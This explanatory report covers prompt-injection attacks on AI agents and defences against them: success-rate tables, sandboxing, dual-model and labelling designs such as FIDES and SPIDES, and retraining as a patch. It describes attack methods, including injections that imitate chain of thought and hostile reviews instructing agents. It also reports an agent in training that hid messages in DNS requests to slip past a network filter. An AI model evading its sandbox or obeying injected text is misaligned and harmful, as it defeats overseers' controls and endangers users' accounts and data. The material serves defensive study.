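Automated attackers can also make training more effective. In earlier work on image recognition, training a model against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection from new ones. Models became robust only when training included a continuous search for new attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack the search covered. OpenAI's loop includes such a search, so its models should resist attacks better than the twelve defences did, at least when the attacks are like those its own attacker finds.

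### How often attacks succeed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish attack success rates, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. These rates often appear in a system card, the long document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's figures need some care because they cover both direct and indirect attacks. A direct attack comes from a user who tries to override higher-priority instructions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. An indirect attack is the kind that threatens people whose agents read text written by strangers.

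Direct attacks now almost never work in OpenAI's tests. About 0.05% of the direct attacks that GPT-Red wrote succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) both report that a GPT-6 successor resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but a noticeably smaller share of indirect ones.

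Anthropic's results vary with what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026, but the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Digital Applied (2026) gives coding figures for two later models, taken from Anthropic's June system card.

| Model | Month reported | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
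|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Indirect attacks, average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Indirect attacks through documents, emails and web pages | 8.5% |
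| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | Reported alongside GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |

This table is not a reliable way to rank the models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol came out within about a month of each other, and the gap between 8.5% and 2.87% may well be due to different tests. Opus 4.8 did worse in coding tests than the older Opus 4.6, probably because Anthropic's attacks had become stronger. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach. Both companies released newer models in November, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so current rates may already be lower.

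Results within a single test are better evidence, and they have improved a lot. Fable 5's attack success rate for coding is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

### A hundred attempts at 1%

Vardanyan (2025), who has built and run a browser agent commercially, writes in *Building Browser Agents* that even a 1% attack success rate is an unacceptable risk if an agent has its user's full access to banking, email and company systems.

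Part of the reason is that attackers can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is about 63%. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%, an attacker would need 24 attempts for a better than even chance of success. With a parameterised query, *p* is zero, so repeated attempts don't help.

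Real attempts are not independent, as the Opus 4.6 figures show. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have had a 79% chance of at least one success. In the actual test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who had failed several times was likely to keep failing. The formula can therefore badly overstate the danger from someone who keeps attacking one well-defended agent. Even with Anthropic's added safeguards on, though, 57.1% of these attacks succeeded within 200 attempts.

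An attacker who targets many people doesn't need the attempts to succeed independently of one another. If one page reaches a million agents and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of hijacked agents is 10,000, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. All users of a product run the same model, so the outcomes may be strongly correlated. In that case, the attacker may hijack no agents on most days and a great many on the day a new wording works.

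Repeated attempts can also give an attacker away. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. A careful attacker would make those tries on a private copy of the same product, where the victim's security team can't see them.

### Is a low rate good enough?

Browsers never eliminated security flaws either. Some important websites were still open to cross-site scripting in 2016, and Lawrence notes that the list of defences against memory flaws has kept growing since Data Execution Prevention. People can use a browser safely without proof that it has no flaws, so it seems unfair to demand that proof for agents.

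The comparison with browsers is a good answer to anyone who thinks agents must be perfect before they are useful, but browsers and agents fail in different ways. After a browser flaw is patched, an attacker has to find another, which takes skill and often money. If a model resists 99% of attacks, anyone can still find one that works by rephrasing a paragraph.

OpenAI's GPT-Red found that an injection could imitate the model's own chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to The Hacker News (2026), these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in under a year, but a browser patch normally stops a known attack altogether.

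People also fall for deceptive messages. Employees pay forged invoices and give passwords to callers claiming to be from IT, and companies keep operating despite this. They set spending limits, require a second signature for large payments and can sometimes get the money back. OpenAI's comparison with scams implies that agents could be managed the same way, and the company says it wants users to be able to trust an agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

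This comparison seems fair for a single agent with modest powers, but less so for a product with millions of users. A con artist who has fooled one accountant has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious, but a text that fools one copy of a model has a good chance of fooling the others. An agent may also read thousands of strangers' messages in the time a person takes to read ten. And companies rarely give one junior employee access to the bank account, the chief executive's email and every customer record, while an agent in a logged-in browser often has nearly that much access.

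The most hopeful reply is that models will become better than people at spotting manipulation. An agent doesn't get tired, and its developer can train it on more attempted frauds than any person will see in a lifetime. The falling success rates of attacks support this. Models may well be better at this than the average office worker soon, if they aren't already, though none of these tests compared the two.

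OpenAI expects its automated attacker to improve as the underlying models do, and criminals will also be able to use strong models to find attacks. OpenAI can find many attacks first because it has more computing power and can see its agent's private reasoning. But it has to train the agent against every kind of attack that matters, because a criminal needs only one that it missed.

Attack success rates on any fixed test will probably keep falling towards zero, while new kinds of attack start out with much higher rates. It would be stronger evidence that models had learned the boundary if a kind of attack that developers had never trained against failed from the start, even after a determined attacker had spent weeks adapting it. The agents tested in 2026 were still some way from that level of resistance.

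## Sandboxing: limiting what a deceived component can do

David C's advice is to assume that a model will be confused and to limit the damage. Google's engineers took a similar approach with Chrome. They expected attackers to take over the part of the browser that reads web pages, so they put that part in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach.

### Chrome in 2008

Most browsers since Mosaic in 1993 had run as one program with one set of permissions. A flaw in the code for decoding pictures could therefore give an attacker everything the browser could reach, including the user's files. Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, describe how Chrome divided the program in two:

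- The rendering engine parses pages, decodes images and runs JavaScript, which is where browsers have had many of their dangerous flaws. On Windows, it runs with a security token that fails almost every permission check, so it cannot open the user's files.
- The browser kernel stores the cookies and saved passwords, connects to the network and deals with the operating system. It acts with the user's permissions.

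The design assumes that the attacker can get the user to visit a page and knows an unpatched flaw for running their own code in the engine. Even then, the attacker should be unable to install malware, steal files or record what the user types in other programs. The engine has to ask the kernel for anything it needs from outside, and the kernel restricts what it can get:

1. The engine asks for an address. The kernel fetches it if it is a web address, but normally refuses if it points to a file on the user's disk.
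2. The engine draws the page as a bitmap, a grid of coloured dots, and the kernel copies the bitmap to the screen.
3. The kernel receives the user's keystrokes and forwards them to the engine only when the user is typing into the page.
4. When the user wants to upload a file, the kernel opens the window for choosing one. The engine can then upload that file but no others.

Chrome needs no extra permission prompt in step 4, because the user gives permission by choosing the file.

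To estimate how much this would help, Barth and colleagues took the 129 flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008 and worked out which half of Chrome each would have been in.

| Location in Chrome's design | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run code |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering engine | 87 | 38 |
| Browser kernel | 33 | 11 |
| Unclassified | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

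The sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54 most serious flaws, or about 70%. The figure is rough because one published entry for Firefox could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs. A bigger sandbox would not have helped much with the rest. Eight of the eleven serious kernel flaws arose because the browser passed values to the operating system without checking them properly, and some part of a browser has to pass those values.

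Chrome's designers accepted some large security gaps to keep existing websites working. Plug-ins ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. An attacker who took control of the rendering engine could also act as any website, and so read the user's cookies and saved passwords for every site. Chrome passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests. Earlier research browsers had separated websites more strictly, but many sites did not work in them.

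### Site Isolation and Spectre

Google closed much of the security gap between websites ten years later. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes a version of Chrome that gives each website its own rendering process, a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from other programs. If a page contains a frame from another site, a different process draws the frame, and the browser's kernel passes messages between the two processes.

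Google had begun this work to protect users from rendering engines that attackers had taken over. Then, in January 2018, researchers published Spectre, a flaw in processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data. By timing memory reads, a script can use those traces to work out data it isn't allowed to read. A hostile page could therefore read another site's data from the same process, even if the browser had no bugs.

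Browser makers first made the clocks available to scripts less precise, but attackers can build their own clocks. They also changed how browsers translate JavaScript into machine instructions, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and still did not stop several variants of the attack. With Site Isolation, Google assumed that a script might read everything in its own process, so it moved other sites' data into different processes.

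Site Isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code. It increased Chrome's total memory use by 9 to 13% and delayed the first visible content by at most 2.25%. Reis and colleagues say the Chrome team accepted the extra memory use because Spectre was serious and the other remedies were weak. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Google turned the feature on for all sites on desktop, but on Android only for sites that users log into. Mozilla started its own version in April 2018, and The Hacker News (2021) reported on its release three years later.

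### Sandboxes for coding agents

Coding agents already run in sandboxes much like Chrome's. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two limits on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can change files only in the project's folder, and it can reach the internet only through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination against a list. Both limits are necessary because an agent with an open network connection could send out any secret it can read, and one with access to the whole disk could change the files that enforce the network limit.

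The operating system enforces these limits, so they apply to every program the agent starts, however thoroughly an attacker has deceived the model. They also reduce the number of permission prompts, because the agent can work freely inside the boundary. Anthropic's cloud version keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox:

1. The agent asks the proxy to upload its changes, using a credential that works only with the proxy.
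2. The proxy checks the request, including whether the changes are going to the branch the user configured. (A branch is a separate line of work within a project.)
3. The proxy adds the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that credentials kept out of a sandbox can't be stolen from it. Other products place the sandbox boundary differently. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), agents like OpenAI's Codex run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a separate copy of the files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares two systems for personal agents. IronClaw sandboxes individual tools, while NemoClaw sandboxes the entire agent, which leaves fewer ways around the boundary.

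Such a sandbox would have protected many of the people who installed OpenClaw directly on their own computers. It would not have saved Summer Yue's emails, because OpenClaw deleted them using access she had given it on purpose. *Tracekit Box* (2026) lists three things a coding agent needs for even a small job: a network connection, credentials and a way to hand back its work. An attacker can misuse all three. If a hostile instruction in a project's documentation leads the agent to add harmful code, Anthropic's proxy can confirm that the code is going to the right branch, but that doesn't make the code safe. The code may run automatically as soon as the agent uploads it.

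Data can also leave through permitted channels, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that an injection can use an allowed tool to leak it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to revise its designs after failures of this kind. In 2025 the company said that its sandbox would fully isolate a successful injection. By May 2026 it had written that many of its most surprising security failures were in containment, where it had also put the most engineering effort.

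A sandbox can also fail without an attacker. *Tracekit Box* mentions a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The agent hid its messages in requests to DNS, the system that looks up website addresses. The network filter did not cover those requests.

### Two models instead of one

An ordinary agent does the jobs of both halves of Chrome. It reads strangers' pages, as the rendering engine does, and it also has the user's powers, like the kernel. A sandbox around the whole agent leaves these jobs together. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed separating them. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes material between them. If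 the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can deceive only the quarantined model, which can produce a false summary but cannot send or delete anything. The privileged model sees only the names of the variables, though Willison allowed it to see answers that the controller can check against a fixed list of categories. Bitmaps protect Chrome's kernel in a similar way. A compromised engine can draw a misleading picture, but the kernel never treats the pixels as commands.

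Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A false summary could also mislead the user into doing something harmful.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness and built CaMeL to address it. Willison (2025) explains the weakness in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with a request to send Bob a document he asked for in a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. An attacker who has written in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then carries out the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker. Similarly, most of the serious kernel flaws in Chrome's survey arose because the privileged part used a value it had not checked well enough.

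In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. An email address taken from notes, for example, counts as untrusted, and a rule for sending email can require a known recipient or the user's approval. This approach, called information-flow control, labels data and blocks actions that would break rules about where the data may go or what it may influence. Somebody has to write and maintain those rules, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can.

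FIDES, a system from Microsoft, also uses labels but hides less from the main model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES puts untrusted text into variables that the main model can open if it needs to. Once the model opens one, the software treats it as influenced by untrusted text and blocks risky actions. The main model can often avoid this by asking the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed by email, the quarantined model can first say whether an email proposes one, yes or no. A single yes or no can't carry an instruction, so a policy can let the agent continue.

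Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
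| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded. The checks stopped every attack on either agent, but average task completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. That was still 8 percentage points better than an ordinary agent with the same checks, and the lead grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. Both o1 and GPT-4o are now old, and some failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names.

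Even a better model would be unable to complete some tasks under FIDES. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to block. Costa and colleagues classified over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as requiring the agent to see the data before it can choose its next step.

### Masking parts of a web page

CaMeL and FIDES work with tools that each do one thing, such as sending an email, and that return results with some information about where they came from. On the web, however, the same page may contain a stranger's review and the shop's own price, and a click may open a picture or delete an account.

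*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes software that replaces a web page's reviews, comments and advertisements with placeholders before the agent sees them. The agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden text, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten test websites, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Around 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less to read.

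The restricted answers stop an attacker from passing instructions to the agent, but the attacker can still supply a false number or choice and so influence any action the agent bases on it.

### How SPIDES works

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) applies the FIDES approach to web pages and also checks what the agent does after it has seen untrusted data. Researchers from both the FIDES and masking projects worked on it.

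In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of trusted websites, whose operators label parts of their pages in two ways. The integrity label marks whether the operator can vouch for the content. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, for example only the user and the site. Unlabelled parts of a trusted site count as trusted and public. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public, whatever its labels.

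SPIDES also keeps a label for everything the agent has seen so far. At the start of a task, this label is "trusted" and the set of permitted readers, *R*, includes everyone. When the agent opens a page, SPIDES hides any part that would make the label stricter and shows a variable name instead. That means it hides untrusted text from a trusted agent, and hides any text whose permitted readers do not include all of *R*. The agent can use a variable in three ways:

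- It can give the variable to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another hidden variable.
- It can put the variable into an action without seeing the contents, if the rules allow it.
- It can open the variable. Its own label then becomes untrusted if the contents are, and *R* shrinks to the readers that both labels permit.

Before each action, SPIDES applies one of the following rules.

| Action | Rule |
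|---|---|
| Reading a page or switching tabs | Always allowed |
| Clicking, opening an address or submitting a form on a trusted site | Nothing untrusted may have influenced the agent or the input |
| The same actions on an untrusted site, or filling in a form on any site without submitting it | Either nothing untrusted has influenced the action, or the destination may read all the data involved |
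| Running code in the browser | Always blocked |

If a click or form breaks its rule, SPIDES prompts the user to approve it. The rule for clicks is stricter on trusted sites because SPIDES assumes the user has accounts only on those sites, so a click there might spend money or delete something. On an untrusted site, the main danger is that data leaks out.

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a shop page that sells earbuds.

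| Part of the page | Label | What the agent sees at first |
|---|---|---|
| Product name and price, £79.00 | Trusted, public | The full text |
| Latest customer review | Untrusted, public | The words "Latest review" and a variable name |
| Last digits of the saved card | Trusted, readable by the user and the shop | A variable name |

The review gives the earbuds five stars and includes an instruction to email a stranger. If the user asked the agent to buy the earbuds, it can go ahead, because it has seen only the shop's own text. If the user wants to know what the review says, a quarantined model can summarise it without exposing the agent to the instruction. The summary might be wrong, but it can't trigger a purchase.

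Suppose the user wants the earbuds only if the review is good. To decide, the agent has to open the review, or at least the quarantined model's verdict on it. From then on the agent counts as untrusted and needs the user's approval to click the "buy" button. If it has also opened the card details, it needs approval to type anything into another website, because only the user and the shop may read those details. If it opens the card details but not the review, it can still type them into another website without approval. SPIDES assumes that this action follows from the user's own request, much as Chrome treats the choice of a file as permission to upload it.

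### The MicroNet test

Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They wrote 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks were designed to make the agent do something harmful with the user's account, and the other half to leak private data. The attacks came from hostile websites, from users' posts on trusted sites and from frames.

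In 50 of the attacks, as soon as a hostile instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's chosen actions, so these results do not depend on how easily an injection deceives each model. The other six attacks supplied false data, and the models chose their own responses. The ranges below cover five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

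| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| Content masking | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SOPGuard, the origin-based design discussed earlier, did badly mainly because it checks only data that moves between sites. In one attack, a direct message on the social network contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard allowed this in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address but stopped it from clicking "Save changes", because the hostile message had influenced it. SOPGuard also interrupted harmless work. When the agent had to copy a product's name from one shopping site to another, SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in four.

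Content masking stopped every attack that relied on instructions. Only attacks that used false data succeeded, in 43 to 63% of attempts, depending on the model.

SPIDES reduced task completion relatively little. With GPT-5.6 Sol, completion fell from 91% without a defence to 86% with SPIDES, and with the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra it fell from 88% to 77%. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without, but for an unrelated reason. Without SPIDES, Anthropic's safety filters blocked some tasks that contained passwords, which SPIDES hides from the main model. The cost per task roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

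The 0% figure follows largely from the design, so it depends on the assumptions behind it. The websites in MicroNet had correct labels. The test also assumed a perfect user, who approved every harmless request and refused every one that an attacker had influenced. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. Real users would probably approve some of the bad requests, especially if their agent seemed to recommend them, as the agents in Hossen's tests did.

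### What SPIDES takes for granted

The labels are reliable only if website operators are honest and careful. An operator who forgets to label a comment section exposes the agent to every comment, because unlabelled content counts as trusted. Cross-site scripting would let an attacker change the labels. Users must also keep their lists up to date, since SPIDES treats private data on an unlisted site as public.

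SPIDES works with a text version of each page, so it does not cover agents that look at screenshots. It also cannot always distinguish between people who use the same website. If a message is meant for one friend on a social network, the label can restrict it to that network but not to that friend.

Iqbal (2026) objects in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that operators often could not label their pages correctly even if they tried. The median site among the thousand most popular includes content from 66 outside companies, whose scripts add to the page while it loads. Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element. It then shows the model one element at a time, so the text of an advertisement can't affect the decision about the "buy" button. On 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's model, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary agent. The attacks that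 got past INTACT's model could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The restriction disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

INTACT could therefore work without changes to websites. But it trusts whatever a site's server delivers, which would normally include reviews and comments by strangers. SPIDES covers those if the operator labels them, so each approach handles some cases the other misses.

ceLLMate checks requests instead of page content. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, point out that a rule about clicks makes little sense, because the same spot on the screen can do different things on different pages. Every action that affects an account eventually sends a request to the website, however, and the request shows what the action would do. Each site publishes a list that explains its requests, along with possible rules, such as a spending limit of $50. A language model chooses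 the rules that fit the user's task, and the browser enforces them. This added 7.25 to 15% to the time tasks took.

The check does not depend on why the agent sent a request. If the user has allowed purchases under $50, a hostile review can still make the agent buy the wrong $40 item. SPIDES would prompt the user about that purchase, but it has no way to set a spending limit.

### How far the precedent holds

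Chrome's sandbox sacrificed few features because a rendering engine doesn't need direct access to the user's files. This precedent is a good guide for restricting an agent's unnecessary powers. A coding agent seldom needs the user's holiday photos or actual GitHub password, so blocking access to them barely reduces its usefulness. Vendors can build these sandboxes without anyone else's help, and several already have.

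It is a weaker guide to the powers an agent does need. An assistant that handles email has to be able to send it, so its developers can only control what may influence its use of that power. In 2025, FIDES lowered the task completion rate by about 34 percentage points, while SPIDES lowered it by 5 to 11 points with the three models whose results the safety filters did not distort. The tests were too different for a direct comparison, and SPIDES could ask a perfect user for approval. Still, the newer result suggests that a web agent can remain useful when reading is separated from acting.

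Some of the downside will remain even with perfect models, because users sometimes want someone else's text to direct the agent. In those cases, the software can limit the consequences, for example with a spending cap, or ask the user. But each question gives an attacker a chance to mislead the user.

Chrome's history suggests that vendors will add the separation in stages. In 2008, Google shipped the parts that worked with existing websites. It took another ten years to separate sites from one another, work that Spectre made more urgent near the end. Chrome's current agent has a partial version of the dual-model design in its User Alignment Critic, but the model that plans the agent's actions still reads the pages. Hiding untrusted text from that model as thoroughly as SPIDES does will probably take much longer, because it depends on labels that millions of websites would have to supply.

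## Automatic updates: how fast fixes reach users

A sandbox limits what an attacker gains from a flaw, while a patch removes the flaw, but only on machines that install it. The Blaster worm and most of the hostile web pages of 2005 exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched.

Browser makers eventually got fixes to users faster by installing updates without asking. Companies that host AI models can deliver a change even faster, but retraining a model doesn't remove a weakness the way a patch does.

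### The patch gap

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw. With an open-source browser such as Chrome, this happens as follows:

1. Somebody reports a flaw privately, and an engineer writes a fix.
2. The engineer adds the fix to Chrome's source code, which anyone can read.
3. Attackers compare the code before and after the change, work out what was wrong and write an exploit.
4. Google tests the new version and releases it.
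5. Each user's browser downloads the new version and starts running it.

Until step 5, an attacker can use a flaw that Google has already fixed. Security engineers call this period the patch gap, and an attack that exploits it an N-day attack. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* quotes Google's estimate that a fix typically takes weeks to get from the main code to the stable version. Vendors who keep their source code secret have a patch gap too, because attackers can compare the old and new program files.

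Google (2026) restricts access to a bug's details until most users have the fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, usually keeps its detailed reports private for several months. This slows attackers, but they can still study the changed code.

### From downloads to silent updates

In the mid-1990s, users had to find and download new browser versions themselves. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) describes the update methods that had replaced this by early 2009.

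Microsoft updated Internet Explorer through Windows, which had included an update service since Windows 98. From October 2003 it released security patches on the second Tuesday of each month, because companies wanted a predictable schedule. It made exceptions only in emergencies, as in December 2008, when it rushed out a patch for an Internet Explorer flaw that attackers were believed to have used on more than two million computers.

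Firefox downloaded updates automatically, then prompted the user to install them with one click and restart. Opera only notified users that a new version existed. They had to install it from scratch, which took about ten decisions, such as where to put the program and whether to accept the licence.

Google's Chrome, released in 2008, checked for updates every five hours, even when the browser was closed, and installed them in the background without asking the user. The new version ran the next time the user started Chrome. Users could not turn off automatic updates.

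People had practical reasons for putting off updates. After an earlier study, many wrote to the researchers that updates interrupted their work, sometimes in the middle of a presentation, or gave them a new interface they didn't like. The Register (2009) reported on another study by Duebendorfer, Frei and a colleague, which found that ease of use influenced updating far more than perceived threats did. If that is right, removing the update prompt would have done more to get people to update than warning them about attacks.

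### Three weeks after a release

Duebendorfer worked for Google, and the two researchers used the company's web server logs to compare the browsers. Every time a browser requests a page, it sends its name and version number. The researchers counted each browser once a day, using a Google cookie to recognise repeat visits. For each major version (Firefox 3, for example), they then calculated the share of that day's users who had the newest release. The table shows the best recent release of each browser after 21 days, and a later release of Safari.

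| Browser | How users got the update | Share on the newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 1.0.154.48 | Silently | 97% |
| Firefox 3.0.8 | One click and a restart | 85% |
| Safari 3.1.1 | Through Apple's system updates | 53% |
| Safari 3.2.1 | The same, but only on a recently patched Mac | 33% |
| Opera 9.63 | By reinstalling the browser | 24% |

Three weeks after a release, 76% of Opera users were still on an older version, about 25 times the share of Chrome users. Firefox users updated slightly faster than Chrome users for the first few days, probably because Firefox's prompt got people to restart. Many Chrome users left their browser running, so the new version was on their disks but not in use.

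These percentages leave out people on an older major version, such as Windows 98 users, who could not install Firefox 3. They also leave out Internet Explorer, which sent only its major version number. Duebendorfer and Frei guessed that its percentage would fall between Safari's and Firefox's.

Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera* noted that the study might be biased, since it was by a Google engineer and favoured a Google product. Chrome had left its test phase only in December 2008, so its users may have been unusually keen on new software. The two Safari releases are better evidence that the update method matters. They went to users of the same browser a few months apart, and the share who updated fell by 20 percentage points when Apple made updating harder.

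### What silent updating required

Silent updates need a single vendor that can replace the program on every user's machine. Anyone who takes over that vendor's release process can do the same. The attack on Cline, for example, spread as an official update.

Websites also have to keep working after each update, or users will resist the next one. Most public sites kept working, but many companies had old internal programs that might break. These companies often ran their own update servers and installed patches when it suited them. Google still offers an "Extended Stable" version of Chrome, with a slower release schedule, to organisations that cannot keep up with the normal one (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes*).

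Finally, users had to give up control over which version they ran. Duebendorfer and Frei acknowledged that some experienced users disliked this, but pointed out that most people had already accepted it with web applications such as online email, which providers change constantly without asking users.

An AI model that runs on its developer's servers is much like a web application, in that the developer can move every user to a new version within a day and nobody has to download anything or restart. Users never controlled which version they ran, so automatic updates don't take that control away from them. Compatibility may cause more trouble than it does for browsers, because web standards define what a browser should do with a page, but no standard defines how a model should carry out a request. A retrained model may therefore handle familiar tasks differently. A business that has built an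 agent around one version may want to keep it, just as companies kept old versions of Internet Explorer.

### Retraining as a patch

A developer can patch a hosted agent for all its users at once, as OpenAI did in December 2025 with an update to ChatGPT Atlas that came out of the loop of simulated attacks and retraining described earlier. The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports, and it could lead the agent through tens or even hundreds of harmful steps. OpenAI also uses such findings to improve the safety instructions the model receives and the monitoring around it, which should take less time than retraining. If criminals start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same loop.

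The method has become more powerful since then. In July 2026 OpenAI described training GPT-Red, its automated attacker, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and still finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. It found a successful indirect injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios that it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.3, and says that each release has resisted attacks better than the last without becoming less capable.

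Still, retraining lowers the attack success rate without fixing any particular vulnerability. In June 2026, half a year after the December update, LayerX's puzzle still worked on Atlas. Anthropic's attempt to fix the same problem in its own product failed, and after 144 days Microsoft had not fully stopped the self-copying instructions in Copilot for Word. These companies can update their products quickly for everyone, so the delay comes from finding a change that works.

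Retraining could also undo earlier gains, because it changes the same internal numbers that produced them. OpenAI instead reports that GPT-Red's success rate fell steadily from one model to the next, but a developer would notice a relapse only on attacks that it tests again. Programmers rerun old tests after ordinary patches for the same reason, and one run is usually enough to confirm that the fix for a missing length check still works. With a model, each old attack needs many runs, because the model may resist it fifty times and fail the next time.

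Developers cannot push updates to some agents. Anyone who has downloaded a model to run on their own computer keeps the old version until they replace it, like a browser user in 1996. A new model also does not repair a badly written tool or remove a malicious skill. Browser plug-ins caused a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2008, researchers and vendors reported 125 flaws in Apple's QuickTime alone, and an up-to-date browser did not protect a user whose copy of QuickTime was old. Duebendorfer and Frei urged plug-in makers to adopt silent updates too.

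### Hundreds of fixes at a time

Browser makers are now using AI to find flaws in their own code. Mozilla had experimented with older models for a few years, and it built its current system after Anthropic sent it a batch of Firefox flaws in February 2026. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the system works like this:

1. An AI model receives one file of Firefox's code and an instruction to find a flaw in it.
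2. The model writes a test that should trigger the flaw, and runs it.
3. If the test fails, the model revises its theory or drops it. This step filters out the plausible but false reports that had made earlier AI models useless for the job.
4. The system checks whether Mozilla already knows about the flaw.
5. Engineers write and review a fix.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found 271 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. One flaw the model found was 20 years old.

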